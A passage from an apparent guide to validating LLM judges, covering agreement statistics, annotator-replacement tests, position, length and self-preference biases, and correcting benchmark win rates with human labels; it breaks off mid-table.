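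A larger comparison, without human scores, gives better evidence that scales aren't interchangeable. Li and colleagues had each LLM score all the items in the datasets on all three scales and measured how well its scores agreed across scales. The average ICC was 0.74 on MT-Bench and 0.96 on judgments of moral choices. For the small model Mistral-7B, the ICC on MT-Bench was 0.48. A developer who validates a judge on one scale and then switches the prompt to another scale should therefore repeat at least part of the validation.

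The overall ICCs of 0.8 and above are also weak evidence of agreement on open-ended answers, because they combine tasks with very different scores, and a wide range of scores raises the ICC. LLM scores were slightly closer to people's on MT-Bench than on a sentence similarity dataset, with average differences of 8.5% and 10.2% of the 0-to-5 scale. Yet the ICC was only 0.517 for MT-Bench, compared with 0.905 for sentence similarity, because the judges were worse at telling the MT-Bench answers apart.

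### From fixed cutoffs to a comparison with people

None of these numbers has an inherent passing threshold. *Judge's Verdict* sets two. Its 54 judges and three experts compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and scored each as wrong, partly right or right. To pass, a judge first needs a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. Its kappa with the experts must then be no more than one standard deviation below the experts' average kappa with each other, which was 0.801.

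Thirty-six judges passed the first step and 27 passed both. GPT-4o passed only the first, with a correlation of 0.818 and a kappa of 0.728. As an illustration, the paper describes a judge that scores 0.3 too low on a scale from 0 to 1 and has an excellent correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

The second step is better than the first because it adjusts to how hard the task is. A kappa near 0.80 is realistic when raters check answers against a reference. On MT-Bench, people agree far less than that, so the same cutoff would reject every judge and every labeler. But the standard deviation in *Judge's Verdict* comes from only three pairs of experts, so it is an unstable basis for a cutoff. Allowing 1.96 standard deviations instead of one would have raised the number of passing judges from 27 to 33.

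### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues propose a statistical test for whether a judge represents a group of annotators about as well as one of the group's own members does. The test needs at least three people who label the same items.

The test first leaves out one annotator, then compares that person's choices and the judge's with those of the remaining annotators. On each item, the one that matches more of the remaining annotators gets credit, and both get credit for a tie. For example, if Ana, Ben and Cleo compare pairs of answers and the test leaves out Ana, it compares her choices and the judge's with Ben's and Cleo's.

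| Item | Ana | Judge | Ben | Cleo | Who gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | Both |
| 2 | B | A | A | A | Judge |
| 3 | A | B | A | Tie | Ana |
| 4 | A | B | A | B | Both |

Suppose that, out of 100 items, only the judge gets credit on 15, only Ana on 20, and both on 65. The judge's advantage probability against Ana is the share of items on which it gets credit, which is 80%, and Ana's is 85%.

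The judge doesn't have to beat Ana outright. Because it is cheaper, the test allows it to fall short by a margin, ε, which Calderon and colleagues suggest setting at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A one-sided t-test then checks whether the shortfall is reliably smaller than ε. Here the shortfall is 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.059, so for experts

t = (0.05 − 0.20) / 0.059 ≈ −2.5

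which gives a p-value of about 0.006, and the judge wins against Ana. If Ana were a crowdworker, t would be about −0.8 and the p-value about 0.20, so the judge would not win.

The procedure repeats this for Ben and Cleo and requires lower p-values, since three tests give three chances of a false win. A judge passes if it wins against at least half the annotators. Its advantage probabilities, averaged over the annotators, give a single score for comparing judges.

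The choice of ε strongly affects whether a judge passes. In an analysis of four LLMs, nearly every judge passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost none passed when it was below 0.05. A developer should fix ε before seeing the results, based on how serious a wrong label would be.

Calderon and colleagues say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough with an ε of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with an ε of 0.1. The t-test needs at least 30 items. If the example had only 30 items in the same proportions, the judge would no longer win against Ana, even with an ε of 0.2. If only one expert is available, the developer can recruit non-experts and test whether the judge or the non-experts come closer to the expert.

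None of the six LLMs in the full study passed on MT-Bench, even with an ε of 0.2. GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time and had an advantage probability of 0.77, but did not win against any of the three experts. Failing the test means the data didn't show a judge to be close enough to a person, which doesn't prove that it is worse, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the 2023 finding that GPT-4 was on par with people. Most of these comparisons had just two expert labels, so leaving one expert out left only one vote to match, and that vote was often debatable. In repeated samples of 100 comparisons, GPT-4o won against 40% of the experts on average when it reasoned before answering, which is not far from passing.

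### An advantage probability of 0.841

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) used the advantage probability to check GPT-5-mini as a judge of persuasive writing. They asked 288 people to choose the better of two arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each person judged 10 pairs from a pool of 50. GPT-5-mini chose the majority's favorite in 72.0% of pairs, and its advantage probability was 0.841. The researchers conclude that the judge is well aligned with people on this topic.

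An advantage probability of 0.841 sounds better than it is, because the judge gets credit whenever it agrees with the person left out. With two options and dozens of votes per pair, it loses credit only when it sides with the minority and that person sides with the majority. People in this study agreed with each other 56.0% of the time, so by the formula for the human ceiling, one person sides with the majority at most about 67% of the time. A coin flip sides with the minority half the time, so its advantage probability would be about

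1 − 0.5 × 0.67 ≈ 0.66

GPT-5-mini is therefore well above a coin flip, but the scale effectively starts at 0.66 and not at 0.

The same arithmetic also counts in the judge's favor, because it implies that most of its misses were close calls. GPT-5-mini sided with the minority on 28% of pairs but lost credit only 15.9% of the time, which implies that people split about 57 to 43 on the pairs it got "wrong".

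It is less clear whether the judge did better than a typical participant. It matched the majority on 72% of the 50 pairs, compared with at most 67% for one person, but its score has a margin of error of about 12 points. Adding more pairs would reduce that margin much more than recruiting more people.

### Swapping one human label for the judge's

The alternative annotator test doesn't suit data like this, where each person labels only a few items. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to such data by testing whether a panel of annotators agrees as well after the judge replaces one person on each item.

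The test needs at least three human labels per item, from any mix of people. A computer draws a random sample of the items, allowing repeats, and picks three human labels for each. It then copies this panel of labels, replacing one of the three at random with the judge's label. If the human labels for an item are A, B and A, and the judge's label is A, the copy might be A, A and A. The computer measures agreement in both panels with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters, and repeats the process several hundred times.

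The judge may lower agreement slightly, by a margin that depends on how much people disagree:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

The judge passes if the loss stays within the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions. Suppose the human panels have an average alpha of 0.49, as on MT-Bench, and the mixed panels 0.47. The margin is 0.051 and the loss is 0.02, which leaves 0.031 to spare on average. If the worst 5% of repetitions are at least 0.04 below that average, the judge fails. Doubling the number of items would shrink the 0.04 to about 0.028, and the judge would pass.

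Omar and colleagues checked the test with simulated annotators whose accuracy they controlled. Judges more accurate than the annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Less accurate judges passed less than 5% of the time. On an image dataset with known labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is better support than most validation methods have, although recognizing objects in photos is a very different task from choosing between two travel posts.

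On 20 real datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with the default prompt and in 95 with each judge's best prompt. The second figure is probably too optimistic for a developer, because trying several prompts on the same items gives a weak judge several chances to pass. Using fresh items for the final test would solve this. Judges that passed with 300 items typically needed about 110, or about 330 human labels.

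The margin and the test become uninformative when people barely agree. If a judge that answers at random replaces one person in a panel of three, only one of the three pairs of raters still consists of two people, so alpha falls to about a third of its former value. The random judge fails when human agreement was 0.30, because the loss of 0.20 exceeds the margin of 0.07, but passes when it was 0.05, because the loss of 0.033 is within the margin of 0.095. The loss equals the margin at a human agreement of about 0.13. In the simulations, random judges began to pass when human agreement was below 0.10, and Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when it is 0.2 or higher.

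Many preference datasets fall short of that. Alpha was 0.118 in the study of persuasive arguments, 0.12 in two datasets of preferences between AI-generated images, and 0.04 for videos. MultiPref, the text dataset with four annotators per pair, reached 0.28. When alpha is below 0.2, a developer would do better to write clearer instructions or recruit more suitable raters before testing any judge.

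Passing the test also shows only that a judge matches the preferences annotators share. When Omar and colleagues simulated two groups with different tastes, a judge that always followed the larger group passed easily. If the judge should represent both groups, they suggest running the test separately within each one, which requires at least three labels per item from each group.

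## Checking whether the judge responds to quality or to something else

A judge can match many human votes by responding to length or other surface features instead of quality. A developer can test for this by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the verdict changes.

| Possible problem | Procedure | Number | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer order | Judge every pair in both orders | Share of verdicts that reverse, and toward which position | Many reversals, mostly toward one position |
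| Length | Pad an answer without adding information, then compare it with the original | Share of padded answers that win | Padded answers win regularly |
| Convincing mistakes | Grade answers to questions with known solutions, with and without a reference answer | Share of wrong answers accepted | The share is high, or drops sharply with the reference |
| The judge's own writing | Compare votes for the judge's own wrong answers with votes for other models' wrong answers | Difference between the two rates | The difference is clearly above zero |
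| Insensitivity to quality | Make one edit that preserves quality and one that changes it | Share of correct reactions to each kind of edit | The verdict rarely changes when quality does |

### Answer order

To test position bias, Zheng and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, producing 80 pairs of very similar answers. As a judge, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, favored whichever answer came first on 30%, and favored whichever came second on 5%. Claude-v1 was consistent on only 23.8% and favored the first answer on 75%. Renaming the assistants in the prompt cut that 75% to 11%, so Claude-v1 was mostly reacting to the name "Assistant A". The test was deliberately hard, and even people could not always tell the answers apart.

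In 2026, Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that went to the first answer. Across their 21 judges, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Closely related models can differ a lot, as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125 despite Pro's low score. A newer model isn't always less biased than an older one, since GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and GPT-4o 0.045.

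If there are no ties, this measure equals

(share of pairs reversed toward the first answer − share reversed toward the second) / 2

By this formula, GPT-4's 2023 result would be (0.30 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.125, although near-identical pairs make reversals more likely. Reversals in opposite directions cancel out in this measure. A judge that chose whichever answer came first on 20% of pairs and whichever came second on another 20% would score a perfect 0, even though 40% of its verdicts would depend on the order.

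Ties may distort the measure too. Llama 3.3 70B reversed only 7.7% of its MT-Bench verdicts, which should limit its position bias to 0.039, but its reported bias was 0.057, possibly because ties counted as verdicts against the first answer. If so, a judge with no position preference that called 10% of pairs a tie would score 0.05. Reporting the share of reversals and their direction is safer.

Developers should run this check on their own prompts, because reversals are more common on hard items. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for reversals, the median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%.

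Small and older open models can do much worse. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open model families reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the answers were swapped. Random indecision can't explain a rate that high. If a judge picks answer A with probability p each time, regardless of order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. The first answer won 77.8% of the time, so by the formula above nearly all the reversals were toward the first position. Judging in both orders and recording reversals as ties would remove this bias but leave no winner in more than half the comparisons.

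### Length

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias with 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the researchers put the new list in front of the old one, so five points became ten. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 did in two (8.7%). With so few answers, GPT-4's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

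Norman and colleagues instead measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they conclude that length bias has become a much smaller practical concern, at least with the single pairwise rubric they tested.

Longer answers hardly won more often than shorter ones in this test. But the correlation doesn't control for quality, so adding length could still change a verdict. Suppose the longer answer is worse in 60 of 100 pairs. An accurate judge would pick the longer answer 40 times. A judge that wrongly favored length in 10 of those 60 pairs would pick it 50 times, and its verdicts would show about zero correlation with length.

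The correlations are also surprisingly low. Surface features such as length predict about two thirds of the MT-Bench votes, and these judges agree with about 83% of them. If length is part of what makes the votes predictable, even an unbiased judge's choices should show some correlation with it. The differences between the judges mean little, since the sampling error of a correlation from 2,391 comparisons is about 0.02.

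Padding answers tests for length bias more directly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) added the same harmless text to answers in LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges. Its measure of length bias was 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. One of these, MiniMax M2.7, had the lowest length correlation of all the judges in the other study, 0.0004. The studies used different questions and prompts, so their results don't contradict each other, but a near-zero correlation doesn't guarantee that padding has no effect.

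The padding must add no meaning, which is hard to achieve. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a model padded scientific sentences with phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known". For 67% of 46 edited sentences, most annotators decided that one version claimed more than the evidence supported. A person should therefore check a sample of the padded answers.

The human labels need checking too. A developer can count how often they match a rule that always picks the longer answer, or always the shorter one. Chen and colleagues found that always picking the shorter answer was correct on 59.7% of RewardBench pairs, even though the benchmark's creators had tried to control for length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that accuracy alone, meaning agreement with the labels, can hide a judge's quirks. It found length bias in three of four judges but not in the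 fourth, a Skywork model.

### Convincing mistakes and reference answers

GPT-4 made other mistakes like its wrong verdict on the price of ten books, a problem it could solve on its own. Zheng and colleagues had it judge LLaMA-13B's and Vicuna-13B's answers to ten math questions, once in each order. With the default prompt, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 trials.

Asking GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to six, but it still often copied a mistake from the answers it was grading. Reference-guided grading avoids this by having the judge solve the problem in a separate prompt, without seeing the answers. The developer then adds that solution to the grading prompt. This cut the failures to three. Because GPT-4 wrote the reference itself, the improvement came from solving the problem without the influence of wrong answers, not from outside knowledge.

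This only works if the judge can solve the problem. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 open models on mathematics, factual questions and code. Models that solved more problems were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. When the judge can't solve a problem, the reference answer has to come from a person, a stronger model or a program.

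Counting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately shows whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on checking short science answers against ten-item checklists. The correct marks were known because Zhu had constructed the answers. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, Haiku was wrong on 4.7% of the items, nearly always by being lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the missing items and rejected 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five might remove a large share of the errors.

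### The judge's own writing

GPT-4 gave its own MT-Bench answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. Zheng and colleagues did not take this as proof of self-preference, because both judges also favored some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the data were limited. For example, a judge that favors detailed answers would favor its own if they were detailed, along with detailed answers from any other model.

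Tasks with checkable answers can separate self-preference from real differences in quality. Chen, Wei and colleagues studied pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a math problem, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one in the pair. If its answer is correct in 96 of 100 such pairs and it chooses all 96, then choosing its own answer in 86% of the other four adds only about three mistakes.

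Even the 86% may have a cause other than the model favoring its own writing. A model that got a problem wrong may find a wrong answer convincing no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They measured the probability that the judge would vote for each answer, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with the 86%.

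On 20 math problems that Qwen2.5-72B had got wrong, its average probability of voting for its own answer was 54.1%, compared with 34.1% for other models' wrong answers. The difference, 20 points, is its self-preference. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was −4.7 points, so it was slightly less likely to vote for its own mistakes than for other models'.

Across 37,448 evaluations, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this comparison, and about half the experiments no longer had statistically significant results. But individual judges can differ greatly from the average. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, seven of the 11 judges still significantly favored their own wrong answers, and Llama 3.3 70B did so by 23 points. The results for open-ended tasks are less certain because other language models decided which answer was worse.

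Other studies have also found that differences in quality can look like self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an independent "gold" score from the score a judge gives its own answer, so that a high score for a good answer doesn't count as bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 favored its own selections over other models' by the largest margin, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After controlling for quality, the study found no significant self-preference on any criterion.

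A judge may also favor models from its own family. Awuni and colleagues studied this with judges and answers from four families, and no judge evaluated its own answers. They compared the support that one family's answers received from different judges, because comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others makes a judge from a strong family look biased. In the table, support is the share of comparisons won, with ties counted as half.

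| Family of the answers | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference between judges | Result of the obvious test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Qwen and Yi, acting as judges, both gave their own family's answers about 8 points more support than the other judges did. The obvious test makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look neutral because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. Controlling for human verdicts on 248 pairs did not shrink this extra support. Familiarity may explain part of it, since the judges found text from their own family much easier to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

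These were older models, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones. A lift of 3 to 8 points matters little when one model is far better than another, but it could reverse the result when two models are close. In close comparisons, it makes sense to use a judge from a family that neither model belongs to.

### Why repeatability is not enough

Like GPT-6 Luna, Qwen 3 8B was repeatable but flawed. It had the highest test-retest reliability in the study by Norman and colleagues (0.992) but also the worst position bias (0.192). This is unsurprising because the researchers ran the judges at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly the same each time. If the order of the answers misleads a judge once, the same order will probably mislead it again. Norman and colleagues recommend that when test-retest reliability is above 0.95, developers confirm that position bias is below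 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) found the same problem with scores for single answers. Nine people and two small judges that run on a local computer scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. The answers came from a version of GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards.

| Judge | Same score in all three runs | Correlation with human scores | Average error in points |
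|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 |

The average correlation between pairs of human raters was 0.967, so disagreement among them can't explain the low correlations. Both judges scored the answers too high, LLaMA by an average of 23 points and Qwen by an average of 9.5. This is strong evidence against these two judges on these answers, but it doesn't show how larger judges would do on better answers.

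Taking a majority vote over repeated runs doesn't solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of LLMBar pairs with one vote and 48.2% with five. The gain was small because the votes tended to be wrong on the same pairs.

Internal consistency, another common reliability statistic, measures whether the items on a checklist tend to rank answers the same way. It also has limited use for checking a judge's accuracy. In Zhu's experiment it was 0.522 for Claude Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so it could not distinguish a judge that made errors from one that made none. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only the mix of answers moved the statistic from 0.01 to 0.68. Developers need labels from outside the judge to check whether its verdicts are right.

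### Whether the verdict changes when quality changes

Most of these checks detect changes in the verdict that shouldn't happen, so a judge that accepted every answer would pass the tests of order, length and repeatability. *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, from August 2026, therefore also tests whether the verdict changes when it should.

Chen and colleagues tested judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, a quality that small edits can change. A model edited each claim, and a model from another family checked the edit. Three annotators compared the two versions without knowing which was the original, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence supported. This left 246 edits that changed the correct verdict and 96 that preserved it. Seven judges, none from the model families used to write or check the edits, graded the claims.

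Suppose a forecasting method helped in some tests in one river basin, but not in all of them.

| Claim | Edit | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The method may improve performance in this basin. | None | Supported |
| In this basin, the method may improve performance. | Different word order | Supported |
| The method improves performance in this basin. | "May" removed | Goes too far |

A judge that calls all three claims "supported" is stable, but it has missed the only edit that should change its verdict. The judges in the study changed their verdicts after 8.4% of edits that reordered clauses (ideally 0%) and after only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge such as "may" (ideally 100%).

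Overall, the judges kept 94.5% of the verdicts they should have kept and changed only 31.9% of those they should have changed. The second figure is the main finding, because the researchers partly fixed the first in advance. Each judge gave a grade, and the researchers chose a cutoff that kept its verdict the same after at least 90% of the preserving edits. Without this step, a judge could score well on the second test by changing its verdict after any edit.

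Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge, detecting 56.1% of changes in quality, and Llama 4 Scout was the least sensitive, detecting 9.3%. But when the researchers had the judges grade the same items again, Haiku repeated its grade only 41% of the time, while Scout did so 97% of the time. Someone choosing between the two by repeatability would have picked Scout, the less sensitive judge.

The 94.5% doesn't cover length, because the researchers left out the longer versions after annotators disagreed too much about whether they made the same claim. The 31.9% is not an estimate of how often judges miss differences between chatbot answers. A judge may have lowered its grade for a change, but not by enough to cross the cutoff. Each judge also graded one claim at a time, and might have detected more changes with both versions side by side.

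The same method can test a judge of chatbot answers. For the problem about Jane's 12 apples, one edit could turn the correct solution into a numbered list, and another could change the final "3 each" to "4 each". The judge should rate the list version equal to the original, unless people prefer one of the formats. It should prefer the original to the version with the wrong number, whichever comes first. About 100 edits of each kind, checked by people, would show how often the judge is right on each kind, to within 10 percentage points.

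## Using judge scores to compare models and correcting their errors

A judge that fails some of these checks can still pick the better of two models. The accuracy of that comparison depends most on whether the judge's errors favor one of them.

### When errors cancel out

Suppose people prefer model A's answer in a share h of comparisons. The judge picks A in a share t of the comparisons where people prefer A, and in a share f of those where people prefer B. Leaving ties aside, the judge's win rate for A is

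j = t × h + f × (1 − h)

If h is 42% and the judge is right 78% of the time whichever model people prefer, then t is 0.78, f is 0.22, and the judge picks A in about 46% of comparisons. Its errors go in both directions, so they shrink B's lead, but with enough comparisons the judge will still rank B first.

Another judge picks A in 90% of cases where people prefer A and in 30% of cases where they prefer B. It reports a 55% win rate for A. Solving for h gives

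h = (j − f) / (t − f) = (0.55 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) ≈ 0.42

This judge is also right about 78% of the time, but it picks the wrong winner. In 1,000 comparisons, it credits B with about 42 of A's wins and A with about 175 of B's. Collecting more verdicts would make A's 55% win rate more precise without correcting this bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found the same problem in identifying the top models on a fixed budget. Choosing the comparisons more efficiently raised the share of top models found only from 50% to 51%, but also correcting for the judge's bias raised it to 82%.

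Even if a judge's errors are lopsided, its win rates put models in the right order when the benchmark compares every model with the same baseline and t and f are the same for all of them. The order can be wrong when t and f differ between models, for example because one model writes longer answers.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, on yes-or-no questions, a judge weaker than the models it judges can reverse their ranking. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. Model X gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model Y gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If the judge's answers are used as the answer key, X scores 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, while Y shares only 5 and scores 85. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B supplied the answer key for ten leading models on MMLU. It was right on 79% of the questions,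 but the resulting ranking was badly out of order.

A high agreement rate doesn't rule this out. At 85% agreement, a model's score can be up to 15 points too high or too low, so the judge is only guaranteed to order two models correctly if they are more than 30 points apart. This is the worst case, and real judges usually do better, but developers still have to test directly how well a judge ranks models.

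### How automatic leaderboards compared with Chatbot Arena

The usual test of a judge is to compare its ranking of models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes. AlpacaEval, an early automatic leaderboard, had GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. Models could raise their scores just by writing longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed.

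They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

P(judge prefers the model) = sigmoid(model term + length term + instruction term)

The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's. After fitting the regression, the researchers set this term to zero and averaged the predictions over all instructions. Suppose the length term is 0.6 and the other two terms add up to −0.2. The model's predicted chance of winning is 60%, but it falls to 45% when the length term is set to zero, as if the two answers were equally long.

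With length control, the same prompts moved the baseline model's win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although chance could explain the increase (p = 0.07). *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method also needs each model to give both long and short answers. AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, its score at equal length is an extrapolation.

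Arena-Hard used harder prompts to separate the models better. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers sorted 200,000 Arena prompts into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo rated each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for problem-solving, and the researchers drew 500 prompts from the highly rated topics. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's answers with those of an early GPT-4, seeing each pair of answers in both orders, for about $20 per model.

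The table shows how three benchmarks compared with Arena's ranking of 20 leading models in April 2024.

| Measure | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval with length control | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with Arena | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Pairs of models the benchmark could separate | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Confident agreement with Arena | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |

A benchmark separates two models if their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Confident agreement gives a pair of models 1 point if the benchmark and Arena both separate them in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0 if either can't separate them. The average should therefore never exceed the share of pairs the benchmark separates, but it does for Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. The reported averages probably include only the pairs that Arena could separate.

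The paper's best-known figure is a 98.6% correlation with human rankings. This figure was calculated after correcting both the judge's verdicts and the Arena votes for length and formatting, with only hard English prompts on the Arena side. The correlation was 93.2% against the ordinary English ranking. It also varied with the judge, from 70.5% with Llama 3 70B to 95.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Why a high rank correlation says little about close models

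MT-Bench had a rank correlation of almost 0.90 but could separate fewer than a quarter of the pairs. Rank correlation mostly reflects whether strong models rank above weak ones, which is easy to get right. For n models, with d the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose a benchmark ranks 20 models but swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on to the bottom. Every rank is off by one, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 120/7,980, or 0.985, although the benchmark got all ten of these pairs wrong. Reversing only the top four models gives the same correlation. The correlation above 0.98 that Arena reports for its reward model may hide similar errors.

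The correlation also depends on which models are compared. Length-controlled AlpacaEval's correlation with the Arena ranking was 0.98 over 38 models in its own paper but 0.92 over the top 20 models in the Arena-Hard study. The narrower range of models is a likely reason, though the two studies may also have used different versions of the ranking.

In 2026, the models at the top of Arena are very close. In the week of November 16, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of the rankings, Gemini 4 Carbon led with an Elo score of 1527, and Gemini 4 Argon had 1520. The models in seventh to tenth place were within 2 points of each other. By the usual Elo formula,

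P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

a 7-point lead means winning 51% of the time. The leader would beat the model in 22nd place, 39 points behind, only about 56% of the time.

Even Arena's votes can't always determine which model ranks higher. In early September, IT之家 listed the top two models with overlapping scores of 1507 ± 5 and 1505 ± 4, although the leader had more than 27,000 votes and the runner-up more than 72,000. Arena is still the main point of comparison. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major lab uses it and that its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

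The original AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are less useful for comparing current models. Both use a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the baseline, and today's best models probably beat it on nearly every prompt, which makes them hard to tell apart.

### Correcting a win rate with human labels

A developer can correct a judge's win rate by having people label a small random sample of the comparisons. Suppose people label 200 comparisons and prefer model A in 84, or 42%. The judge picks A in 76 of those 84 and in 36 of the other 116, or 56% of the sample. It picks A in 55% of 10,000 further comparisons that have no human labels.

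One method estimates t and f from the sample and puts them into the formula for h. Epidemiologists use the same formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here t is 0.905 and f is 0.310, so

h = (0.55 − 0.310) / (0.905 − 0.310) ≈ 40.3%

Prediction-powered inference instead subtracts the judge's average error in the sample from its win rate on the rest. The judge's win rate was 14 points too high in the sample, so the estimate is 55% − 14% = 41%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for samples of any size.

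Both methods are versions of a single formula with different weights, w:

estimate = human rate in sample + w × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate in sample)

The weight is 1 for prediction-powered inference and 1 / (t − f) for the error-rate method. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference uses the weight that gives the smallest margin of error. The table shows the results of each method on the example, assuming there are so many judge verdicts that only the human sample adds uncertainty.

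| Method | Weight | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 42.0% | ±6.8 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.59 | 41.4% | ±5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 41.0% | ±6.2 points |
| Estimated error rates | 1.68 | 40.3% | ±9.3 points |

The error-rate method does worse here than using human labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to being worth using. By their formula, a judge that errs equally in both directions must be right more than about 85% of the time for the method to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini met this condition on AlpacaEval data, which researchers still use to test such methods.

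With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six Arena models, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to rank models with similar win rates.

### Labels from other comparisons

The error-rate method is more useful when the human labels come from a different set of comparisons. It assumes only that t and f are the same in both sets, while prediction-powered inference also needs the judge's average error to be the same. Suppose the labels come from an earlier test in which people preferred A 60% of the time. With t at 0.9 and f at 0.3, the judge's figure would have been 66%, 6 points too high. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 6 points from the new 55% and give 49%, while the error-rate method would give the true figure of 42%.

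Using one set of error rates for every model would save a lot of labeling, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that it can fail badly. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows estimates of this gap based on grades from one of the judges, Mistral Large.

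| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
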